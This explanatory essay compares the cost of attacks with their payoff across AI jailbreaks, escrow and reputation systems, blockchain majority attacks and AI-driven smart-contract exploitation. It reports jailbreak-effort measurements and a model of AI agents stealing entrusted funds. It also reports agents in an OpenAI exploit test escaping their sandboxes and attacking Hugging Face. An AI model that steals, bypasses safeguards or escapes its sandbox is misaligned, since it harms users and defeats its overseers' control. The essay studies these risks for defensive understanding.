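AI companies put filters around their models to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The worst failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject. Because attackers can reuse it, the effort needed to find one measures a filter's strength better than the share of single attempts the filter blocks.

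The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general bypass in the first system for requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute found a general bypass in every system it had tested. Its tests also cover other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, so they don't measure filters alone.

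In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies put the time needed to break the safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to break. In one public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

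Anthropic has paid outsiders to test its filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a general bypass, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a public challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a general bypass. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a general bypass in a further programme (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

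The filters then got better at separating honest requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, which turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no general bypass. A check that uses little compute screens every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter, so it can be strict without refusing many honest users.

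The first version raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, while the new one refuses 0.05 percent of them. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the first version would refuse about 38 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and the new version about five. The new version also adds about 1 percent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 percent for the first. The company made these measurements of its own product.

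It isn't always clear what counts as a bypass. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek covered a researcher's June 2026 claim to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, already-public information. By Anthropic's account, the researcher got past a filter but gained nothing from it.

### From hours of effort to a price

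If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the general bypass in the UK institute's first test cost about $33 and the one in its second cost about $1,400. The hourly rate is a guess, but it doesn't affect the ratio between them, so the fortyfold increase is more reliable than either price. That increase is still based on only one test of each system.

The size of a bounty is a poor guide to what a criminal would have to pay for the same work. A $15,000 prize for 3,000 hours of work comes to at most $5 an hour. Few experts would accept that wage, so many participants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or reputation.

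Unsuccessful testing gives a rough minimum for the time needed to find a general bypass. If testers find such bypasses at random and at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one implies, with 95 percent confidence, that finding one takes at least about 570 hours on average. At $200 an hour, that is about $110,000. But attackers learn as they go, and a better attacker might need far less time. The dollar figure is also based on human labor, though software can now do much of the work.

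For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and calculated what it would cost to find a general bypass with its tools. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58. FAR.AI found no general bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices, and that a skilled attacker would probably find many more ways in.

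An attacker's cost per use is any of these prices divided by the number of uses. A $1,400 bypass that works 1,000 times costs $1.40 per use, while one that the company notices and blocks after ten uses costs $140. AI companies can update their filters quickly, as mail services do, but only for models that run on the companies' own computers. People who have downloaded a model can cheaply remove its safeguards and keep using it, and the developer can't repair their copies.

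The payoff is harder to estimate than the cost. A bypass is worth only what it adds to the attacker's other options. If a model with weak safeguards is good enough for an attack, nobody has a reason to spend $14,000 bypassing stronger ones. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity bypasses therefore includes how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, along with how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can discover it.

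One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that affected widely used software and became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same bypass would now score zero, because every scanner can find Log4Shell. An attacker's gain from a bypass can therefore fall to nothing while the filter and the effort needed to beat it stay the same.

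For cybercrime, the cost of a bypass can be roughly compared with its payoff. In the ransomware model described earlier, a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, so a $1,400 bypass that led to even one extra success in 100 attacks would bring in more than 100 times its cost. However, nobody has measured how many extra successes a bypass produces. No such comparison is possible for biological misuse, because the people the filters are meant to stop mostly aren't after money. The break-even point is therefore hardest to calculate for filters against biological misuse, although testers have measured them more carefully than most others.

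## Escrow, deposits and reputation

The payoff from beating an escrow service is the money in the account, so it is much easier to estimate than the payoff from beating an AI model's filter. It also grows when the safeguard works, because a marketplace that protects payments attracts more customers, who leave more money in escrow. Suppose that breaking into an escrow account costs $100,000 and the account holds $50,000. The safety margin is 2, and a thief would lose money. If the balance rises to $200,000, the margin falls to 0.5, even though the account is as hard to break into as before.

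Reputation has the same weakness. Customers send more business to a seller with a good record, so the seller has more of their money to steal. The seller already holds that money and doesn't have to break in to take it. A platform can require a deposit that the seller loses if caught cheating, but a deposit large enough to deter a small seller may be far too small once the seller has grown.

### What a seller loses by cheating

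Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but all of them hear about it when a seller cheats, and nobody buys from that seller again. An honest seller makes a profit H in every period. A cheat makes a larger profit G, but only once. If the interest rate is r, the honest profits are worth H ÷ r today and the cheat's profit is worth G ÷ (1 + r), so the seller stays honest as long as

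G ÷ H < (1 + r) ÷ r

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 21. A seller who makes $100 a period will therefore turn down any one-off gain of less than $2,100. A seller who badly needs cash may value the future as if the rate were 50 percent, in which case a gain of $300 is enough to tempt them.

Competition can undermine this. If rivals push the price down to the cost of production, an honest seller makes no profit and so loses nothing by cheating, however fast the news spreads. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay a premium above cost to get honest service. They find the idea in Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Investments that are useless outside the business, such as brand advertising, also help because a seller who cheats loses them, much like a stake.

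A higher price premium also makes cheating more profitable, because cheats collect it too. Klein and Leffler show that the premium still works if cheats can't expand their sales too much. At a 5 percent interest rate, the increase must be less than 20 times the seller's normal output. That is a safe assumption for a factory, but production capacity doesn't limit a seller who takes orders online and never ships anything.

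In the model, a cheat also can't come back to the same industry under a new name. That assumption fits the internet even less well, because a new name costs a few dollars on many platforms.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models sellers who can cheat customers and then return to the market. It is mainly about AI agents that trade through new payment and identity standards, but the model fits any seller who can abandon an account. Reputation attracts business, and in each period the agent either does the work for a fee or takes the customers' money and starts again with a damaged record or a new identity.

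| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | money that customers entrust to the agent in one period | varies |
| θ (theta) | share of v that the agent can steal | 0.8 |
| f | fee for honest work, as a share of v | 0.05 |
| κS | stake that a cheat loses, as a share of v | 0.3 |
| a | cost of tying up one dollar of stake for one period | 0.02 |
| κR | cost of starting again | $500 |

An agent that cheats gets (θ − κS)v − κR. An honest one gets fv, minus aκSv for the money tied up in the stake. Cheating therefore beats honest work in the current period when

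[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v > κR

With the example values, the bracket comes to 0.456, so cheating earns more than honest work once the agent handles more than about $1,100. At $10,000, cheating brings in $4,500 and honest work brings in $440. The true break-even volume is a little lower because the formula leaves out the cost of doing the work.

The platform would have to raise the stake from 0.3 to about 0.71 of the volume, or $7,100, to keep an agent honest when it handles $10,000. At $100,000, the stake must be 0.76 of the volume. The share levels off at about 0.77 because the $500 restart cost hardly matters to a large agent, but the dollar amount of the deposit keeps growing with volume.

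In the model, the platform always notices the theft and takes the stake. If it noticed only half of all thefts, the stake at a volume of $10,000 would have to be about $15,000. Few honest sellers could afford to lock up more money than they handle.

So far the calculation ignores future earnings, which are the only reason Klein and Leffler's seller stays honest. Gatta and colleagues include them in their full model, which has a simple solution when reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. Suppose also that a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today, and that a new identity attracts no business. An honest agent with a stake of 0.3 keeps 4.4 cents per dollar of volume in each period, which is worth 44 cents today in total. A cheat gets 50 cents per dollar at once but pays $500 to start again. With future earnings included, cheating pays only when volume is above about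 $8,300, and a stake of 0.32 is enough to deter it at a volume of $10,000.

Whether growth makes an agent more tempted or less depends on how these two amounts compare. Let β (beta) be today's value of a dollar received in the next period. Temptation rises with reputation when

(θ − κS)(1 − β) > f − aκS

Without a stake, this means that the share an agent can steal exceeds the value of earning fees forever, f ÷ (1 − β). In the example, those fees are worth 0.5 of the volume, less than the 0.8 that the agent can steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. If β is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the fees are worth 1.0 and a good reputation keeps the agent honest without any stake. A platform operator would have trouble telling an agent with a β of 0.9 from one with a β of 0.95.

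Cheap new identities can undo that result. Suppose that β is 0.95, there is no stake, and every new identity immediately attracts $1,000 of business. An agent can then steal $800, pay $500 to start again under a new identity, and repeat this every period. Under the same simple solution, small newcomers would cheat and only agents that handle more than $26,000 would stay honest, because only those agents would have more to lose than they could gain from repeated cheating.

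Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. The simple solution was almost exact when reputation changed by a thousandth each period, and became less accurate as the changes grew. Cheating generally paid in fewer situations when a cheat lost their whole reputation than when they kept part of it. A platform that lets a thousand old reviews outweigh one recent theft therefore makes theft pay in more situations.

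A stake also costs honest agents money. At 0.71 of volume, it costs the agent in the example 1.4 cents of every 5-cent fee. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never makes agents that stay honest work harder and can reduce their effort, because it makes extra business worth less to them. They advise setting the smallest stake that prevents theft and suggest paying interest on it. If the cost of the stake exceeded the fee, honest work would lose money and a larger stake might encourage cheating, though they leave that case for later work. They haven't tested the model on a real market, so its thresholds are more useful as a guide to what matters than as predictions.

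### When the escrow holder leaves with the money

Escrow protects buyers and sellers from each other, but it lets whoever holds the money steal from both. In March 2015, the operators of Evolution took the money they held in escrow. Evolution was a darknet market, a hidden website for trading illegal goods, mostly drugs. It had grown quickly after the Silk Road markets closed in 2013 and late 2014. According to Motherboard, it had attracted users by promising that central escrow would reduce fraud.

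ITPro's *Evolution scam* dates the site's disappearance to Wednesday, 18 March. Digital Citizens Alliance's *Illegal Drug Market Operators’ Scam Sends Shockwaves Across DarkNet* (2015) reports 34,000 listings at the beginning of that week, twice as many as Silk Road had, so nothing about the market's size suggested trouble. According to The Washington Post, before the operators left, they pretended to have technical problems that made it difficult to withdraw money. That would have kept money in the accounts, and any new deposits would have added to it.

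Most estimates put the loss at about $12 million, and the Digital Citizens Alliance put it at up to $15 million, but these are guesses by users and outsiders. The operators, known as Verto and Kimble, had earlier run a forum for credit-card fraud, and one buyer told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that people should probably have expected the theft.

Klein and Leffler's comparison also applies to an escrow holder. Suppose a market charges 4 percent on each sale and holds every payment for two weeks. Its escrow account contains two weeks' sales, which equals 50 weeks of fee income. If running costs are small, an owner who expects the market to last for years should stay, while one who expects the police to close it within six months should take the money. Holding payments for four weeks, or halving the fee, would raise the escrow balance to 100 weeks of fee income.

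Growth has less effect on the owner's incentive to steal than on an outside thief's, because when sales double, the owner's fee income doubles along with the escrow balance. The owner's expectations may matter more. The closure of the Silk Road markets brought Evolution new customers, but it also showed Verto and Kimble how their business was likely to end. Nobody outside knows whether this is why they left.

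This failure was as abrupt as any in this field, because one decision emptied every account at once. If 1,000 sellers each held their own customers' money, the market would probably fail more slowly, because some sellers would gain more than others by taking it. Requiring signatures from two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) to release the money would also stop the owner from taking it alone.

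Theft by the holder also happens outside drug markets. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) compares the ways people come to trust others with money, with a focus on cryptocurrencies. Its list of thefts from cryptocurrency businesses includes Multichain, a service for moving coins between blockchains, which lost $230 million in July 2023. Budish gives the cause as either stolen keys or a "rug pull", in which insiders take the money.

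Banks hold far larger sums and rarely disappear with them. Budish attributes this to courts, which can make a bank repay its customers out of its other assets. If those assets exceed the sum in the transaction, customers don't need to care about the bank's reputation. This security is also cheap because the assets still earn a return. Budish cites estimates that it costs less than 1 percent of the assets' value a year.

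### The price of doing without a holder

Bitcoin replaces the trusted holder with a network of computers around the world that keep the same record of who owns what. The record is a chain of blocks, each with up to about 2,000 transactions. Anyone can compete to add the next block by running machines that solve puzzles like those in hashcash. The people who do this, called miners, receive new bitcoins and fees for each block they add. If two versions of the record conflict, miners are supposed to accept the one with more computing work behind it.

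Someone with more than half of the Bitcoin network's computing power can rewrite its recent transaction history, which is called a majority attack. The usual aim is to spend the same coins twice. The attacker sends bitcoins to an exchange, waits until the exchange pays out dollars, and then publishes a longer chain in which the bitcoins went somewhere else.

Budish shows with three equations what it costs to make such an attack unprofitable. The first says that miners spend as much as they earn:

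N × c = p

N is the number of units of computing power, c is the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and p is the payment for a block. If mining were profitable, more people would join until the profit was gone.

The second says that the attack must cost more than it brings in:

A × t × N × c > V

The attacker runs A times as much computing power as all the honest miners together, for the time it normally takes to add t blocks, and gains V. Since N × c equals p, the third equation follows:

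p > V ÷ (A × t)

In Budish's main case, the attacker spends an hour making payments and the recipients wait an hour before handing anything over. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest computing power (A) for about 14 blocks (t), so A × t is 20 and the payment for each block has to exceed 5 percent of V, the amount an attacker could gain from one attack. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the system has to pay miners roughly 2,600 times V each year.

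An attacker needs to succeed only once, but the system has to pay for its defence all the time. The cost of preventing an attack also rises in proportion to the possible gain, so if the gain rises a thousandfold, the cost does too. Budish estimates that protecting against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the whole world produced in 2023.

Longer waits help a good deal, because the attacker has to keep the machines running for longer:

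| Time for making payments and waiting | Minimum payment per block, as a share of V | Yearly cost of protecting against a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | $2.6 trillion |
| 6 hours | 2% | $1.0 trillion |
| 1 day | 0.57% | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 0.09% | $48 billion |

If recipients waited a day and an attacker could double-spend an hour's worth of ordinary transactions, security would cost about 3.3 percent of the value of those transactions, close to what card payments cost. With a one-hour wait, security would cost 30 percent. But a payment that takes a day to settle is much less useful than one that takes an hour.

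Even these figures may overstate the attacker's costs, because an attacker whose chain wins also collects the payments for its blocks. Budish shows that these payments cover the entire cost of the attack if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzles don't get harder and the price of the coin doesn't fall.

Gans and Halaburda (2023) show in *“Zero Cost” Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* that the cost can even be negative. When a miner moves existing machines from the honest chain to a secret one, the honest chain loses computing power. The secret chain can then outpace it with less power than the whole network had before, though it adds blocks more slowly than the network did. Users therefore compete for less space, and the attacker can fill each block with the transactions that pay the highest fees. Such an attack could make money without stealing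 from anyone. Gans and Halaburda conclude that the system's rules can't secure it alone and that something outside the system must be deterring miners.

### Majority attacks on smaller coins

As of 2024, nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies. Smaller coins that split off from them have fared worse. Budish lists eight attacks from press reports:

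| Coin | Date | Amount stolen | Blocks rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | unknown | 7,000 |
| Bitcoin SV | June 2021 | unknown | unknown |
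| Bitcoin SV | August 2021 | unknown | unknown |

The first theft from Bitcoin Gold equaled about 74 percent of the coin's average daily transactions in the week before, so the attacker took a large part of what was available. A small coin is especially exposed if machines built for a larger one can also mine it, because an attacker can rent the machines for a few hours without reducing their value.

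Ethereum Classic suffered one attack in January 2019, none for the next year and a half, and then three within a month. This looks like a reusable break, since someone had already shown that the attack worked and repeating it cost no more. But it isn't known whether the same people were responsible or what they spent. The list is therefore evidence that majority attacks happen and recur, but not that they begin at the break-even point in Budish's equations. The press also suspected that some attackers wanted to damage the coin, a motive the sums stolen wouldn't reflect.

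Attackers can rent control of a majority in other ways. Beanstalk Farms, a cryptocurrency project, let its token holders vote on how to use its funds. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens for a temporary majority, voted to send the money to accounts they controlled, and took $182 million. The attacker had to pay for the majority only briefly, but the vote could move all of the project's funds.

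### Making an attack cost more

Bitcoin miners have recently earned about $250,000 per block, which by the third equation protects against attacks worth up to $5 million. Far larger sums pass through Bitcoin, so its survival needs explaining.

Budish's explanation is that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are useless for almost anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would become worthless. An outside attacker would need about $12.5 billion worth of them, so the attack would cost about 2,500 times as much as running the machines for a few hours. An attacker who already mined would need half as many. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in 2022, participants put up coins instead of computing power, and an attacker's coins would lose value in the same way.

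This protection depends on the price falling after an attack, but the price may not fall far. Ethereum Classic was worth $860 million the day before the first attack of August 2020 and $760 million the day before the third, a drop of 12 percent, though other news may also have moved the price. Bitcoin SV was worth more before its second attack than before its first.

An attacker could also want the collapse. Someone who has bet on a lower price profits when confidence disappears. In April 2024 investors held about $24 billion in Bitcoin futures on the major cryptocurrency exchanges, which gives an idea of how much such a bet could earn. A hostile government might attack without placing a bet, because its aim would be the same fall in value that deters a thief. Honest owners lose their money in either case.

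Ethereum is designed to punish only the attacker. A block becomes final only after holders of at least two-thirds of the staked coins sign it. If two contradictory blocks both become final, holders of at least one-third of the stake must have signed both, and the system can confiscate their coins. This works like the stake in Gatta and colleagues' model, with the punishment written into the software.

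An attacker with two-thirds of the stake can escape confiscation, because they control which transactions go through and can withdraw their stake before the system takes it. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved in 2024 that a system can reliably punish smaller attackers, but only if network delays stay below a known limit. Someone with more than a third of the stake can also halt Ethereum by refusing to sign. Budish calculates that halting it for a day would cost 0.09 percent of the honest stake, and for a week 4.7 percent. Ethereum penalises failure to sign only slowly because an honest participant may have lost their connection.

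Many of Budish's critics reply that Bitcoin's users could agree to restore the old record and change the mining method, which would make the attacker's chips useless. This might well work once. But it would also make honest miners' chips useless, and if the new method ran on ordinary computers, the next attacker would have to pay for only a few hours of computing. Bitcoin's safety would also depend on a group of influential people after all, and a bank that had lost a billion dollars might not want to leave the decision to them.

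Others point out that conventional finance is expensive too, since banks and card companies can charge high fees when they face little competition. Budish accepts this but argues that its costs grow differently. A country pays for its courts and police once, and the threat of prison protects both small and large transfers. Even counting all American spending on police, courts and prisons, plus everything the financial industry earns, financial security would cost about 0.1 percent of the value of transactions.

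Courts could protect cryptocurrencies in the same way, by jailing attackers or making them pay. Budish agrees that this would work, but Bitcoin's inventor wanted a system that didn't need courts. Punishing attackers would also require finding them, and Evolution's customers were in no position to ask the police for help.

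## Sandboxes and contract code

A thief can also steal cryptocurrency by finding a mistake in a program that holds it, which doesn't require outspending the miners. Ethereum and similar blockchains run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, without an employee approving each payment. Anyone can send instructions to a contract and, in most cases, read its code. If the rules contain a mistake, a thief may be able to empty the contract in one transaction that nobody can reverse.

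Like contract code that holds money, a sandbox that confines a program is safe only until someone finds a flaw in it. A spam filter that gets slightly worse lets through slightly more spam, but a sandbox with an unknown flaw can go from stopping every escape one day to stopping none the next. For both sandboxes and contracts, most of an attacker's cost is in finding the flaw. Using it again costs very little, so many such flaws are reusable breaks.

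The operator of a sandbox can repair it, which is often impossible with a smart contract. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 thefts from smart contracts between 2020 and 2026, and the owner could have replaced the contract's code in only 153 of them. In the others, the flawed code stays on the blockchain permanently.

### What it costs to find a flaw

Bug bounties give a rough idea of the price of a flaw. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) puts the reward for a serious flaw in a large project at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Common flaws earn far less. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the paper cites an average bounty of $501 on HackerOne, at companies with millions of users.

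As with AI filters, though, a bounty is a poor guide to the cost of finding a flaw. If a flaw costs $5,000 to find and the bounty is $500, nobody will look for it for the money. If the bounty is $50,000, people should keep looking until the next flaw would cost about that much to find. A large bounty that stays unclaimed for years is therefore some evidence that the code is expensive to break, but a small unclaimed bounty shows very little.

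A large number of reports also used to suggest that flaws were easy to find. AI-written reports like those that swamped curl have made the count unreliable, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes this as a general problem.

The computing cost of a search is a more direct measure. In the case described earlier, a search that used about $20,000 of computing found a flaw that people had missed for twenty-seven years. That software was well tested, and obscure software costs much less to search.

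### Why cheaper search endangers small targets

Carlini and colleagues start from a simple equation:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and developing it

Suppose each victim is worth $1 to an attacker. A program with 10 million users is then worth $10 million, so even spending $1 million to find a flaw would pay off. A program with 10,000 users is worth $10,000. Fewer people have tested it, so a flaw might cost only $20,000 to find, but the attacker would still lose money. The obscure program is fifty times cheaper to break but has the better safety margin (the cost of an attack divided by its payoff), 2 against 0.1. An attacker has to work out how a program functions however few people use it, so with fewer users the cost falls much more slowly than the payoff.

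If AI cuts both search costs to a tenth, the popular program is still worth attacking, but the obscure program's margin drops from 2 to 0.2. There are a great many obscure programs, and if their margins are similar, a steady fall in search costs could make many of them worth attacking at about the same time.

Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see how close attacking them was to being profitable. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per serious flaw, and the researchers judged that such attacks weren't profitable yet.

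Checking the reports probably matters more than the $270. If a person paid $50 an hour needs an hour to check each of the 54 reports, that adds $2,700 and brings the cost of a serious flaw to $990. With fewer than 1,000 users per extension, the attacker would have to make about a dollar from each user to break even. A model that could check its own reports would remove most of this cost. The flaws would also last, since only one of the developers the researchers contacted replied and fixed the extension.

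AI can also raise the profit per victim by doing the work on each victim that, in Herley's argument, keeps most attacks from scaling. Carlini and colleagues had a model read the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair with a coworker, which a blackmailer could use. But running a model that good on all half a million emails would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot to spend to find one affair.

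Searching the same emails for passwords was closer to being profitable. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found about 600, so the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. One of these models was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at the task. Lower model prices do not ease the shortage of go-betweens, though.

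### Robbing contracts in a simulator

Software can test an attack on a smart contract by running it on a copy of the blockchain and checking whether the attacker's balance has gone up. Because the result is a sum of money, smart contracts are one of the few places where researchers can compare the cost of an attack directly with its payoff.

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models, with eight attempts each, together robbed 207 of the contracts in simulation and took $550.1 million. However, the training data for some models may have included accounts of these thefts. Of the 34 contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended, the three best models together robbed 19 and took $4.6 million. A year earlier, models could rob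 2 percent of such contracts and take about $5,000.

Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. The researchers calculate that the amount taken doubled every 1.3 months, but a trend that depends so heavily on two contracts could easily look different in another sample. In one of the two, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw. Opus took more because it also looked for other pools of money with that flaw and emptied them.

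A real thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws, so the $4.6 million isn't profit. For a fairer test, the researchers ran two models on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws, again in a simulator. The scan with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, so an attacker would have made $218. The safety margin for all the contracts together was 0.94.

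The scan found only two flaws, so its small profit was due in good part to luck. The more valuable one was worth about $2,500, and without it the scan would have lost more than $2,000. The same flaw was as easy to exploit in June as in October, but in June, when the market for the contract's token was at its peak, it would have been worth nearly $19,000, more than five times the cost of the entire scan.

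When profit is this thin, a fall in cost raises it sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by 70 percent. If the cost of the whole scan fell as much, the profit would rise twelvefold, from $218 to about $2,650, with no change in the contracts. Xiao and colleagues also expect attackers to save money by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have flaws.

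Both flaws put real money at risk outside the simulator. An independent rescuer moved the money out of the first contract before anyone could steal it. Four days after the models found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. Nobody knows whether the thief used AI.

### Why attackers break even first

Gervais and Zhou (2025) made a similar calculation for attackers and defenders in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. Their system, A1, lets a language model write an attack, try it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it up to five times. They found that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind they tested, an attacker breaks even when a successful attack brings in $6,000, while a defender breaks even when the attack would have brought in $60,000.

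The first figure is fairly easy to reconstruct. Their most expensive model cost an average of $3.59 per attempt and succeeded with 54.2 percent of the flawed contracts in a standard test. To find one usable flaw, it would have to examine about 1,845 contracts:

$3.59 × 1,000 ÷ 0.542 = about $6,600

The assumed rate of one in 1,000 also seems reasonable. Xiao and colleagues found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, or 0.7 in 1,000. Their attempts were cheaper, so their cost per flaw was only $1,738.

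The defender in this comparison is an outsider who reports flaws for a bounty. A thief takes all the money in the contract, while the defender gets only what the owner chooses to pay. If bounties are a tenth of the money at risk, a contract has to hold ten times as much for the defender to profit from searching for flaws as it does for a thief, which explains the tenfold gap.

An owner who scans a single contract of their own doesn't face this gap. If the contract holds $60,000 and a thief would take all of it through a flaw, a $3.59 scan prevents an average loss of about $33. The scan is worthwhile for any contract that holds more than about $6,600, which is also the thief's break-even point. So the asymmetry comes from leaving the search to outsiders and paying them a fraction of what they save. Owners who scan before release still have to know how to repair what they find.

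Contracts holding between $6,000 and $60,000 are in the worst position, because thieves have a reason to search them for flaws and bounty hunters don't. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection, $49,000, falls within that range.

Gervais and Zhou also tested much cheaper models, which succeeded 15 to 17 percent of the time at one or two cents per attempt. If those rates held for live contracts, finding a flaw would cost roughly $60 to $130. The cheap models would mostly find the easier flaws, but a thief could run those models first and then use the expensive one to look for the rest.

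Speed matters as well as cost. Gervais and Zhou used the timing of past attacks to estimate how often a defender with A1 would have acted before the thief: 86 to 89 percent of the time if the defender detected the flaw at once, and 6 to 21 percent after a week's delay. The estimate assumes that only defenders have such a system. If thieves have it too, defenders presumably have less time.

### How good the agents really are

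Benchmarks give widely different results for how many contracts an AI agent can steal from. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that the company built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, from 117 serious flaws found in 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent at exploiting them, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent. The models did worse at finding all the flaws in a project and at repairing them.

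OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training ended, so a model might remember a flaw instead of discovering it. Its researchers reviewed only the newest part of the test and found at least four "high severity" flaws that they believe can't be exploited. In one, the supposed theft depends on cancelling the same order twice, which the contract prevents.

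*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 22 thefts that took place after every tested model's release. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts resulted in a complete theft. Peng and colleagues conclude that developing the attack is a serious obstacle, whereas EVMbench had suggested that an agent that finds a flaw can usually exploit it.

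That is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where models stole from more than half of the recent contracts. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, information about the contract and software for finding the best way to sell stolen tokens. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather information and prepare tokens themselves. A criminal group could build the same aids once and use them on every contract, so the SCONE-bench conditions may be closer to what a serious attacker would have. Like OpenZeppelin, Peng and colleagues have a competing interest, since one of them works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company.

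Their tests ended in early March 2026, and models have improved since. By June, Huang and colleagues had tested newer ones on 200 past thefts. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at $2.39 per contract. It scored 43.7 percent, where a full score meant taking at least as much as the real thief. The agents knew which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, so the $2.39 leaves out most of the search and is better evidence of the cost of exploiting a flaw than of finding one. Some of the thefts were also years old.

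Repairing contracts was harder than stealing from them, because a patch has to block the attack without breaking other users' transactions, while a thief needs only one transaction to work. The same agent's patches stopped 47.9 percent of the attacks, but only 23.4 percent both stopped the attack and let past legitimate transactions go through. Another agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped 98.9 percent of attacks but preserved legitimate use in only 1.1 percent of cases, so its patches mostly broke the contracts.

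### Thefts from real contracts

Real losses are far larger than the sums in these tests. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), and more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, that November. Together, the two thefts come to about 350 times the $4.6 million in SCONE-bench, which leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

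A few huge thefts dominate the real figures, just as they do in the simulations. Huang and colleagues could measure the thief's profit in 539 cases, and those profits totaled $1.1 billion over roughly six years. The mean was $2.1 million, more than 40 times the median. The Bybit theft alone brought in more than all 539 combined.

Yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of whether cheaper search has brought in new thieves. A thousand extra thefts at the median of $49,000 would add $49 million, about 3 percent of what the Bybit thieves took, so small contracts could fail abruptly without changing the total much. One large theft could double the total in a quiet year. Counting thefts by size would be much more informative.

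The simulations do show that automated theft can pay at today's costs. They don't show that thieves have responded.

### The Hugging Face incident

A case closer to a mass response occurred in July 2026 when, over several days, about 700 AI agents from a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents, but some of them got out.

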